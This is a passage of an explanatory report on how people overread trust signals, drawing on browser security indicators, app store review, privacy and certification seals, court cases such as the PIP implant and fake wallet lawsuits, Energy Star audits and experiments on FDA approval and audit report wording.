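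The results for individual sites are less clear. The researchers looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with these certificates. On five of them, people made noticeably fewer visits when the name was hidden, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce only about one difference that large in either direction. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one site remained, where visits fell from 18.6 to 14.3 per person. Differences in how much people browsed overall might explain the falls, since the researchers could not adjust for them, but the owner of that site would still have had reason to ask for a second experiment.

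The main result also has a limit that a larger sample would not remove. People were visiting genuine sites, many of which they must have used before, so they had little reason for doubt. The experiment imitates an attack in which the fake site is perfect except for the missing name. It does not cover a fake at an odd address, where a missing name might prompt someone to check the address more carefully. Both groups saw the padlock, so the experiment did not measure its effect.

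Thompson and colleagues then surveyed 592 people in the United States and 650 in the United Kingdom, showing them a picture of a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Chrome showed a country code after the organisation's name, and for some participants the researchers changed it to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. An attacker could produce something similar by registering a company with the same name in another country. The false codes did not make people significantly less comfortable about logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group remarked that the code was odd. One of them wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Far more people gave the padlock or "https" as a reason for feeling comfortable.

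In August 2019, Google announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) that Chrome 77 would move the organisation's name into the panel behind the padlock. Apple had already removed the name from Safari's address bar. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study, including Google's own experiment, proves the indicator completely ineffective or beyond repair. It bases the decision on the research as a whole and on Chrome's design principles.

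Dark Reading's *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* reasonably argues that the indicator was very useful because almost no phishing sites had the certificate needed to display it. That made it a good signal by Edelman's condition, and a far better one than the padlock. But it could only protect people who used it, and hardly anyone seems to have done so. That may even be part of why so few phishing sites had the certificate, since phishers had little reason to pay for a name that customers ignored.

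### Chrome without the padlock

Four years later Google removed the padlock from the address bar as well. According to the Chromium Blog, more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS by then, so the padlock no longer marked an exception. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites had supported HTTPS. Google's engineers also argued that misunderstanding the padlock was harmful, because nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed it. Some published counts were lower, such as OpenText's 49% for 2022, but the scans from 2026 have since confirmed the claim.

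Three of the five engineers who signed the announcement had run the survey in which only 11% of people picked the padlock's exact meaning and nothing else. The sliders icon that Chrome adopted also appealed to them because it looked more clickable and people already associated it with settings. In an experiment it announced in 2021, Google had replaced the lock for some users with a more neutral way into the site controls. Those users opened the controls more often and expressed no confusion. Google removed the lock entirely on iPhones, where tapping it did nothing. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure on every platform.

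More clicks on the controls are a benefit, but they do not show that anyone stopped trusting bad sites. Google does not appear to have published any measurement of trust in bad sites from before or after the change reached everyone in September 2023. Total phishing counts cannot replace such a measurement. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 425,808 phishing sites for June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, but that figure counts attacks, not victims, and changes for many reasons unrelated to browser icons.

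It is also unclear whether honest shops lost sales. In the 2022 survey, the sliders cut willingness to order from the plant shop by 21 percentage points. A drop near that size across real shops would have badly hurt sellers, who would surely have complained loudly. People were probably less attentive than in the survey, as the researchers had expected, and they may also have got used to the new icon once every site had it.

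Firefox instead uses a shield with a check mark, which is a positive symbol like the padlock. Someone who thought the padlock meant a site was safe could easily read the shield the same way.

### What a seal is worth to a shop

Unlike the experiment on organisations' names, the field evidence on seals shows that the signal changed what people did. Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, analysed a randomised experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at one online shop. They found strong evidence that displaying a seal made people more likely to complete a purchase.

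A large seal provider ran the experiment. Random assignment makes the comparison itself fair, but a provider can choose which shop to test and is more likely to share a flattering result. Other evidence is consistent with the result. Edelman pointed out that any site could show its seal to a random half of its visitors and compare sales, and that hundreds of sites kept paying to renew TRUSTe's seal. He also cited a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

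Özpolat and Jank found in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* that seals were more effective for small retailers and new shoppers. They were also more effective when the basket was worth more, but only in the later stages of a purchase. This fits the idea that a signal matters most to someone in doubt, and it may explain why a seal could increase sales at a shop while an organisation's name made no difference on some of the web's best-known sites. The two signals also differed because a seal sits on the page, where people are already looking, and is designed to sell.

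The same pattern makes adverse selection more likely, since unknown sellers gain the most from a seal. However, Özpolat and Jank found that displaying more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase. Perhaps shoppers think a shop with many seals is trying too hard to look trustworthy, which would fit the scepticism that Lins and colleagues observed.

We can't tell from these sales figures whether the buyers overread the seal. One customer may have bought because she thought the seal guaranteed delivery. Another may have known that it covered only a security scan, and wanted that before typing in a card number. A third may have reasoned that fraudulent shops rarely have seals. Each counts as one extra sale, but only the first misunderstood the seal. The lack of reaction in Chrome is just as ambiguous. People could have carried on as usual with their own bank whether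 they never saw the organisation's name, understood it, or took it for a guarantee of honesty.

A seal provider could measure overreading among people spending their own money, at little cost. It already shows its seal to some visitors and withholds it from others, so it could ask a random sample of buyers in both groups whether anyone had checked that the shop delivers its orders. If a larger share of those who saw a security seal said yes, that would show overreading.

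## Records and cases from app stores, certification marks and seal programmes

Court and regulatory records of individual failures are often better evidence than sales figures, which cannot show why a customer trusted a seal. The records are better because a court or regulator asks who promised what and who checked it. These cases show how harm arises but not how often, because they come to light only when something has gone badly wrong and somebody has complained.

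### What app stores reject and what gets through

In 2025 Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions of new apps and updates and rejected 2.09 million, or 23%. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* sorts the rejections by the guideline section each submission broke.

| Section of the guidelines | Rejections | Share of rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% |
| Legal, which includes privacy | 495,673 | 24% |
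| Design, which includes copycats and spam | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can break several rules. Performance covers faults such as crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, so people overread the statistic if they take two million rejections to mean two million dangerous apps. The safety section deals mainly with offensive content and physical harm, so the 7% is not a measure of fraud either.

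Removals show more about what review misses. In 2025 Apple removed 166,899 apps from a store of about 2.2 million, citing fraud for 90,608 of them. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) adds that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had changed them after approval to commit financial fraud. These typically began as puzzle games or calculators. The reviewers may have judged the first version correctly, but users were relying on that judgement for a different program.

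Google reports that it stopped 1.75 million apps from reaching its Play store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It had blocked 2.36 million apps the year before, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google says the number fell because its defences now deter people from trying. This may be true, but the number would also fall if the store had started to miss more bad apps. The reliability of approval depends on how many bad apps passed, and a store can count only the ones it later finds.

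In 2021 the Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in Apple's store on one day and judged almost 2% of them to be scams. One was a QR code reader that charged $5 a week for something the iPhone's camera already does, according to MacRumors' *Study Finds Up to 2% of Top 1,000 Paid Apps* (2021). SC Media's *Scam apps prevalent in Apple store* reports that the research firm Appfigures estimated the scam apps had earned about $48 million, of which Apple took a cut, and that Apple removed two-thirds of the 18 apps the Post had flagged. The 2% figure cannot be applied to the whole store, because the list includes only apps that make a lot of money, as successful scams do and most honest apps do not. It does show that an app could be popular and approved by Apple and still be a scam.

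App store approval probably still meets Edelman's condition for a useful signal. In 2025 Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store. Someone who installs apps only from the official store will avoid a great deal of malware, even if she overestimates the store's checks.

The privacy label beside each app deserves less confidence, because the developer writes it. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) opened 1,687 iPhone apps and, without tapping anything in them, recorded the data they sent. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share was probably higher, since many apps send more once somebody uses them.

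The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a company's policy may cover many products besides the app. The objection is fair, and a mismatch between two documents does not show which is wrong. Koch and colleagues' measurements are therefore better evidence, though they cover only Apple's store, and developers may have become more careful since then.

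### Fake wallets and Apple's safety claims

Sparrow Wallet is a desktop program for storing and spending Bitcoin. It has no iPhone version, so any Sparrow Wallet in Apple's App Store is a fake. Three people who installed one in 2025 say it emptied their accounts of about $1.8 million between May and August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026). Sparrow's developer, Craig Raw, had complained publicly in January 2024 that a fake was still in the store weeks after he and others had reported it. In 2026 he submitted a placeholder app and used its screenshots to tell people that Sparrow was for desktop computers only. Apple flagged his account for termination over "dishonest activity", then reversed the decision.

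The three sued Apple in July 2026. In their complaint, *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026), they argue that a decade of marketing had led people to believe that every app in the store was carefully reviewed, secure and dependable. Apple replied that it had acted quickly to remove the fake apps and close the accounts behind them.

If the allegations are right, both kinds of error contributed. The customers took a listing as proof that an app came from the company it named, which app review doesn't establish. But Apple's rules forbid copycats, and a reviewer could have found on Sparrow's website that no iPhone version existed. Apple had also encouraged customers to read this much into a listing. In an earlier case, *Diep et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022), the plaintiffs quoted its statement that it wanted customers to "feel good about using every single one" of the apps in its store.

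That case began with Toast Plus, another app that allegedly posed as a cryptocurrency wallet. Hadona Diep downloaded it in March 2021 and typed in the private key that controlled her coins. According to *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, she claimed to have lost about $5,000 and her fellow plaintiff about $500,000. The trial court dismissed the suit, largely under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

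In *Hadona Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), which is not binding precedent, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 protected Apple's decisions to list an app and leave it up, but not Apple's own statements about the store and its review process. Apple also could not use its terms and conditions to escape liability for its own false or misleading statements. The plaintiffs still had to explain why those statements would mislead a reasonable consumer, and whether and why they had relied on them. The court let them try again, without expressing an opinion on whether they were right.

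Reliance on an assurance is hard to prove. In *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (2025), three people who had lost money through other fake trading apps, one of whom lost $1,236,000, argued that Apple's assurances had deceived them. The judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because they had not identified which statements they read or shown that they read them before downloading the apps. This rule is a sensible guard against invented grievances, but it suits overreading badly because people usually absorb a general impression of safety over years, from many sources, and like Nisbett and Wilson's students they may not know what shaped it.

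### TRUSTe's missed annual reviews

TRUSTe promised to review every holder of its privacy seal once a year. According to a JD Supra article on the case, the review was meant to check for changes in the holder's privacy policy or business model, and for compliance with outside programmes such as the US rules on children's data. Consumers could not check whether TRUSTe had done these reviews. A lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited in the same article, pointed out that consumers rely on seals because they cannot test a company's privacy claims themselves.

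In November 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews of its clients' sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also charged that TRUSTe had let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. Visitors could therefore be wrong about when a site was last checked and what kind of organisation had checked it.

TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had done its reviews in a majority of cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). A majority is a low standard for a company that sells annual checks, but the true completion rate was probably much higher. If membership stayed near its January 2006 level of 1,554, about 11,000 reviews fell due over the seven years, and 1,000 missed reviews would be about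 one in eleven.

TRUSTe was at fault here. Whenever it skipped a yearly review of privacy practices, it misled even visitors who knew that the seal meant only that review. Many visitors probably also overread the seal, since Kimery and McCord's participants understood it poorly, but the FTC's case did not depend on that.

TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted an order, which the FTC (2015) finalised the following March. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes, or to give clients wording that does so. It also required TRUSTe to keep more records on its children's privacy programme. These terms made TRUSTe's promise more dependable but did not make the seal easier to interpret. Printing the date of the last review on the seal would have helped with both, because anyone could have seen that a check was overdue.

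### PIP breast implants and the CE mark

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a CE mark. Because implants are high-risk products, PIP needed a notified body to audit its quality system, and it appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standard.

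A patient could easily suppose that the mark meant somebody had tested implants like hers. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that TÜV said its job was only to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants. If that is right, anyone who took the mark as evidence about the gel was overreading it. But no court had to decide what patients believed, and many may never have seen the mark, since surgeons and distributors chose the product for them. Distributors sued TÜV too, so people in the trade had also relied on the certificate.

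Courts disagreed about what TÜV's narrower task required. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded €3,000 to each claimant. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that ruling in 2015, finding that TÜV had met its obligations as a certifier.

In a separate case, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a German patient argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one.

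France's highest court then annulled the 2015 ruling. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it faulted the appeal judges for not asking whether PIP's accounts could have alerted TÜV. The amount of approved gel PIP bought bore no relation to the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court reversed its position and ruled that TÜV should have noticed this "obvious discrepancy", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The ruling covered more than 13,000 women, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) noted that it was the first in which an appeal court held TÜV responsible. Three months later, a Paris court found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to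 Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

PIP committed the fraud, and according to the final French rulings, TÜV failed at the limited check it had undertaken. Any overreading by patients was a separate and very excusable mistake. French judges needed more than seven years to settle what the certificate obliged TÜV to do, so no patient could have worked it out from the CE mark and the number beside it.

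The scandal heavily influenced the revision of EU device law, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The regulation adopted in 2017 requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer they certify unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. An announced visit gives a dishonest manufacturer time to hide the wrong gel. The mark did not change, so patients cannot tell from it that the checks are now stricter.

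### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than comparable models. In 2009 and 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the label on 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of them and rejected two. It had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

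One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its reported energy use was plausible, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner received the label although its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor took 30 minutes to approve. When a dehumidifier's efficiency looked too good, officials emailed the company to check the figure and accepted its assurance that it was right.

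The programme relied on the manufacturer's figures for most products and required verification by an outside body for only four of the 20. Officials are known to have carried out this check on two of the four, and they rejected both fakes. The testing organisation named on the form for a ventilating fan had never tested it, and a light bulb lacked results from an approved laboratory. For the air cleaner, the investigators left the space for a UL file number blank, and officials accepted an email claiming that the product met the standard. The programme never replied about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

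The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program* describes the Energy Star label as a sign to millions of consumers that a product is among the most efficient on the market. GAO argued that consumers rely heavily on the label, citing real companies that had contacted two of its fake firms after finding them on the Energy Star website. Those enquiries came from businesses, so they are weak evidence about shoppers, but they do suggest that some buyers were ready to deal with an unknown manufacturer because of a government listing.

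A shopper who believed that the government had measured a refrigerator's energy use was overreading the label. The mistake was partly excusable, because the programme presented itself as a trustworthy guide and called its process certification. Another shopper might have known that the figures came from the manufacturer and discounted them. GAO's Greg Kutz told ABC News that the public had a right to know what the programme "is and isn't". Clearer wording would have met that demand, but somebody still had to check the figures to stop false ones from earning the label.

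GAO tested only how products entered the programme, so the 15 approvals out of 20 do not show that three-quarters of labelled products were bad. It did not assess the tests that officials and competitors ran on products already in shops. Those tests did find some problems. The Department of Energy, for instance, had ordered LG to take the label off some of its refrigerators by 20 January 2010. Most manufacturers would also hesitate to lie to the federal government, although GAO noticed that the application forms' warning about criminal penalties cited the wrong part of the law.

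Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how officials, who had already planned to have independent laboratories test most types of product before approval, went on to overhaul certification and enforcement. Since 2011, a product has had to be tested in a recognised laboratory and approved by an independent certification body before it can carry the label. These changes brought the programme's checks closer to what many shoppers had assumed. An issuer can correct an overreading by strengthening its checks as well as by persuading people to assume less, though stronger checks cost more.

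### How the law treats unqualified seals and claims

The United States has no general rule that a seal must state its scope. The FTC can act against any business practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and it judges a seal by the overall impression it gives. Under the FTC's guidance on environmental marketing, an unexplained environmental seal probably counts as a claim of general benefit, and the seller is responsible for having evidence for every claim the seal reasonably conveys, even if an outside body awarded it. A seller therefore cannot defend a seal by pointing to the narrow check behind it if reasonable customers would take the seal more broadly. However, the guidance is not binding law and covers only environmental claims.

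EU law relies more on outright bans. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. An authorised seal that people misread falls instead under the directive's general ban on misleading consumers.

A 2024 amendment, which member states must apply from 27 September 2026, goes further for environmental and social claims. It bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme in which an independent party monitors compliance. It also bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Traders may not make an environmental claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part or aspect, a rule that comes close to banning them from inviting people to overread.

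Compulsory marks such as CE fall outside the definition of a sustainability label. A separate EU regulation prohibits markings that could mislead people about what CE means, but it does not require manufacturers to explain the mark on the product. No rules like the new environmental ones cover security seals or app store approval, so anyone challenging them has to rely on the general law against misleading consumers. Neither the American guidance nor the European directive requires an issuer to test public understanding of a seal before introducing it.

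## Experiments on wording and layout

Researchers have tested different wordings for drug approvals, audit reports, browser icons and the labels on household gadgets. Good wording lowers people's trust in the properties nobody checked without lowering their trust in the ones that were checked. A padlock label that made shoppers fear eavesdroppers as well as dishonest sellers would leave them more nervous but no better informed. To tell these outcomes apart, experimenters have to ask about both checked and unchecked properties. Many ask about only one kind, or ask only which product people would choose.

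### What people think "FDA approved" means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. The benefit may still be small, and rare side effects may appear only after many more people have taken the drug. The FDA sometimes relies on a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol level, in place of an outcome patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Surrogates can mislead, and Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) gives the example of two cholesterol drugs, Zetia and Vytorin. Their sales came to $1.8 billion in 2007, and a later study found that they brought patients no clinical benefit.

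Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) ran a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults from a national research panel. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% of participants wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. These figures may be somewhat high because they come from true-or-false questions.

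Participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. A third of participants got no explanation. Another third read that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into benefits for patients, and the rest read this plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks. Participants were then randomised again and chose between a new heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. This time the explanation was that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs, and the advice was to ask for one with a longer track record.

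| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for it if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug and said it was safer | 26% | 41% | 40% |

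A brief explanation alone changed many people's choices, and adding advice made almost no difference. People had evidently worked out for themselves what the explanation implied. The best evidence is in the last row, where the explanation raised the share choosing the older drug by 19 percentage points and the share who both chose it and thought it safer by 15. Most of the people who switched therefore seem to have understood why.

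The effect was still modest. Slides published by the National Academies show that the two heartburn drugs had the same benefits and harms and differed only in their approval dates. Anyone who fully accepted the explanation had no reason to pick the new drug, yet 47% still did, down from 66%. The explanation removed a preference for novelty without making most people cautious. People also made hypothetical choices between drugs shown side by side, which seldom happens in a doctor's surgery. Neither explanation mentioned how effective a drug must be to win approval, so the trial did not test whether a sentence about this would correct the mistaken 39%.

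More recent interviews suggest the same beliefs persist. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), almost all the American patients interviewed knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has more than one route to approval. Many thought approval meant a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is roughly correct. Others assumed that an approved drug helps most people or beats the standard treatment.

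Medical training does not reliably prevent overreading. *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a national survey that 692 of 1,148 doctors answered. The survey found major gaps in their understanding of what the FDA requires before approving a drug and what the agency means by calling one a "breakthrough".

### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence indicates that it may be substantially better than existing treatments. In ordinary English a breakthrough is a definitive advance, so the label can lead readers to assume more than the evidence supports. Up to 2015, every FDA press release announcing the approval of such a drug used the label, and about half also used the word "promising".

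Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the effects of drug-approval wording in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). They randomly gave 597 people one of five short descriptions of the same lung cancer drug, which the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. One description gave only the facts, including that the drug met the breakthrough criteria, without using the term. A second added the word "breakthrough", and a third added "promising" instead. The remaining two explained that the approval was provisional. One of these used the FDA's wording for doctors, which says that continued approval "may be contingent" on further evidence, and the other changed this to "is contingent".

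Either word raised the share of people who thought the drug very or completely effective from 11% to between 23% and 25%. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) reports that the share who thought the evidence strong or extremely strong also rose, from 43% to around 60%. Many people therefore overrated the preliminary evidence even when given only the facts.

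The explanations corrected a specific false belief. Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) reports that 31% of those who read "breakthrough" thought the drug had been proven to save lives, compared with 16% of those whose explanation said "may be contingent" and 10% of those whose explanation said "is contingent". Because the question had a right answer, the drop reflects better comprehension and not just less trust. It is less certain that the firmer wording worked better than the tentative one, since each group had only about 120 people and chance could easily produce a 6-point gap.

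Participants also said which of two drugs they would take for a potentially deadly condition, one described as a breakthrough and the other as meeting the breakthrough criteria. The descriptions meant the same thing, but 92% chose the "breakthrough". This figure probably overstates the word's effect, because someone who sees both descriptions together can reasonably assume, as Grice would predict, that they differ for a reason, whereas a real patient usually sees only one.

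### Saying what nobody knows yet

Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness before anyone has confirmed that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The maker must usually run further trials afterwards. A content analysis that the FDA cites in *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022) found that 27% of drug companies' websites for these drugs had no disclosure about this. Of the disclosures on the other sites, 84% gave the basis for approval, 68% mentioned what was still unknown, 47% mentioned the further trials, and 79% used at least some medical language.

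The FDA tested two wordings of a disclosure on members of the public, along with a version of the website that had none. The technical wording, taken from labels written for doctors, stated that the approval was based on "response rate" and that an improvement in survival or symptoms "has not been established". The plain wording stated that the drug had returned blood counts to normal in a trial, but that "we currently do not know" whether it helps people live longer or feel better. In preliminary results, the plain wording helped people understand the approval, but understanding was low overall.

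Television advertisements for cancer drugs raise the same problem. They often report how many patients' tumours shrank, or how long patients went before the disease got worse, and people easily take either result to mean that patients live longer. In two online experiments with 385 and 406 American adults, researchers added a line to some advertisements for fictional drugs stating that nobody yet knew whether the drug helped patients live longer. Nelson Mullins' *FDA Studies Foreshadow Potential Changes to Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* reports that people who saw such a line were up to three times as likely to answer correctly that the effect on survival was unknown. That figure is the best case, and tripling a low share can still leave most people wrong. Still, the line clearly improved comprehension by naming the benefit that viewers would otherwise have assumed.

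Information about gaps in the evidence also affects decisions. In research from the London School of Economics, Cherla found that Americans' treatment decisions were most affected by learning that the FDA had approved a drug on an unvalidated surrogate outcome (a difference of 14.6 percentage points) and that the size of the drug's effect was uncertain (12 points). Participants were keen to hear about such uncertainties, so the worry that people would rather not know seems misplaced.

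In the United States, a dietary supplement whose label claims to "support memory" must also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The drug experiments give some reason to doubt that this wording works well. Shoppers learn that the FDA did not check the claim, but they must work out for themselves whether anyone else did and whether the pills help memory. The plain disclosure in the drug experiments addressed the benefit directly. Shoppers may also take the supplement statement for a formality because it appears on so many bottles.

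For some health claims about food, the FDA permits wording that grades the evidence, such as "limited and not conclusive". Readers need to know the scale to interpret such a grade, because "limited" could be the lowest level or the second highest. The grade also applies only to the evidence for one claim, but the halo effect suggests that some shoppers will apply it to the food as a whole. Someone who sees an "A" for the evidence that a cereal lowers cholesterol could conclude that the cereal is excellent.

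### Numbers

Krishnamurti later led *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a trial that tested the effect of including numbers in information about a drug used to end early pregnancies. The researchers randomly gave 330 women from American states with differing access to abortion one of three documents: a one-page sheet in the FDA's proposed format, the same format with figures for the drug's risks and benefits, or the manufacturer's longer leaflet. The women then answered questions about the main facts and the quality of the evidence.

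Pitt School of Medicine's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version* reports that the one-page sheet with figures was more informative than the FDA's version and helped people feel better equipped to decide. Krishnamurti praised the FDA's sheet as short and simple but thought it left out nuances about the risks. The team was testing its own design, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the result agrees with earlier work by Schwartz and Woloshin on their "Drug Facts Box", a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms, which most consumers understood in national randomised trials.

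Numbers are more precise than words such as "effective" about how well something worked, but they do not define what the claim covers. A reader who learns that a drug lowered cholesterol in 90% of patients knows only how it affected cholesterol. Because the figure looks so precise, she may be even more likely to forget that nobody measured heart attacks.

### The audit expectation gap

An auditor checks a company's accounts and, if satisfied, issues a clean report. The report gives the auditor's opinion that the accounts are free of errors and omissions large enough to mislead readers. It does not guarantee that the auditor would have caught every fraud or that the company is a sound investment, though many readers expect both. This mismatch, called the expectation gap, already worried accountants when they designed the WebTrust seal.

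ACCA, an international body of accountants, divides the audit expectation gap into three parts. The knowledge gap is the public's misunderstanding of what auditors do. The performance gap arises when auditors fall short of their own standards. The evolution gap arises when the public reasonably wants audits to do more than they do now. Only the knowledge gap is overreading, and better wording could shrink only that part. TÜV's failure to notice the discrepancy in PIP's accounts would be part of the performance gap, and the overhaul of Energy Star was a way to close an evolution gap. ACCA acknowledges that the overall gap has not closed after many years of discussion.

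One attempt to narrow the audit expectation gap was to lengthen the auditor's report. An international standard, ISA 700, requires the report to explain what the company's management and the auditor are each responsible for. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) tested whether this explanation narrows the gap. German auditors and users of financial statements read a summary of a company's accounts, then either the full report or only the auditor's opinion. They then answered questions about who was responsible for what and how reliable the accounts were.

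The explanations had not closed the gap, because auditors and users still differed markedly over the auditor's responsibilities. This failure can't be blamed on readers who knew nothing about accounts. An earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor's Report*, describes the users as financial analysts and students, and covers the Netherlands as well as Germany.

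The design leaves some doubt about which group was wrong. It measures the gap as the difference between the two groups' answers, but auditors are not neutral judges of their own duties, because defining those duties narrowly limits the profession's liability. The French courts eventually held TÜV to more than it had thought its job required. Even so, the explanatory text gives the profession's view, and readers who had absorbed it should have moved towards the auditors' answers.

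More specific information did not solve the problem either. Auditors of listed companies in many countries now describe their "key audit matters", the parts of the accounts that needed most attention that year. *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* (Coram and Wang, 2020) found, in an experiment with non-professional readers, that this disclosure had no effect on the expectation gap by itself. This is unsurprising, because describing where the auditor looked hardest does not explain what an audit can't detect.

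### Icons and words for Chrome

Google's designers had room for only an icon and a word or two. To choose the icon, Felt and colleagues drew eight shapes in five colours each and showed them in pairs to 1,000 Americans. Half the participants picked the icon that better represented a secure connection, and the other half picked the one that better represented an insecure connection. The lock and the shield did well in every colour, but no icon won clearly. The designers kept the lock because many people had already learned to look for it. The test measured whether people associated an icon with security, and an icon can do well on it while suggesting far more security than the connection provides.

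They then tested wording on 6,462 people, about 300 for each combination of icon and wording. Each participant saw a picture of a browser with the web address blurred, and marked which of four things somebody might do: install malware, steal what the participant read and typed, alter the page, or create a technical bug. Since the lock protects only the connection, someone who understood it would worry about malware but not about theft.

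| Word beside the green lock | Feared malware | Feared theft | Feared none of the four | Would browse normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| https | 15% | 10% | 64% | 51% |
| Secure | 15% | 12% | 65% | 41% |
| Secure site | 18% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| Encrypted | 22% | 15% | 56% | 33% |
| Secure and private | 23% | 18% | 53% | 31% |
| Safe | 24% | 19% | 54% | 37% |
| Private | 24% | 22% | 51% | 25% |

For every word tested, more than half of the participants worried about none of the four threats. Felt and colleagues concluded that people took the lock as a sign of general security rather than of a secure connection. The researchers still chose "secure", partly because it made the fewest people feel unsafe. But "secure" also tied with "https" for the smallest share of participants who worried about malware, so by that measure it was one of the two worst choices for preventing overreading.

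The SSL Store's *Why Chrome Tells You That HTTPS Sites are "Secure"*, a post on a certificate seller's blog, says that "private" was the label least likely to make people expect too much protection, because more of them realised that a site with that label could contain malware. But people who saw "private" were also the most likely to fear theft, which encryption prevents. The two fears rose and fell together across all seven words, and fear of malware never exceeded fear of theft by more than 7 points. The wording changed how much people trusted the page but hardly changed their understanding of what the lock covered.

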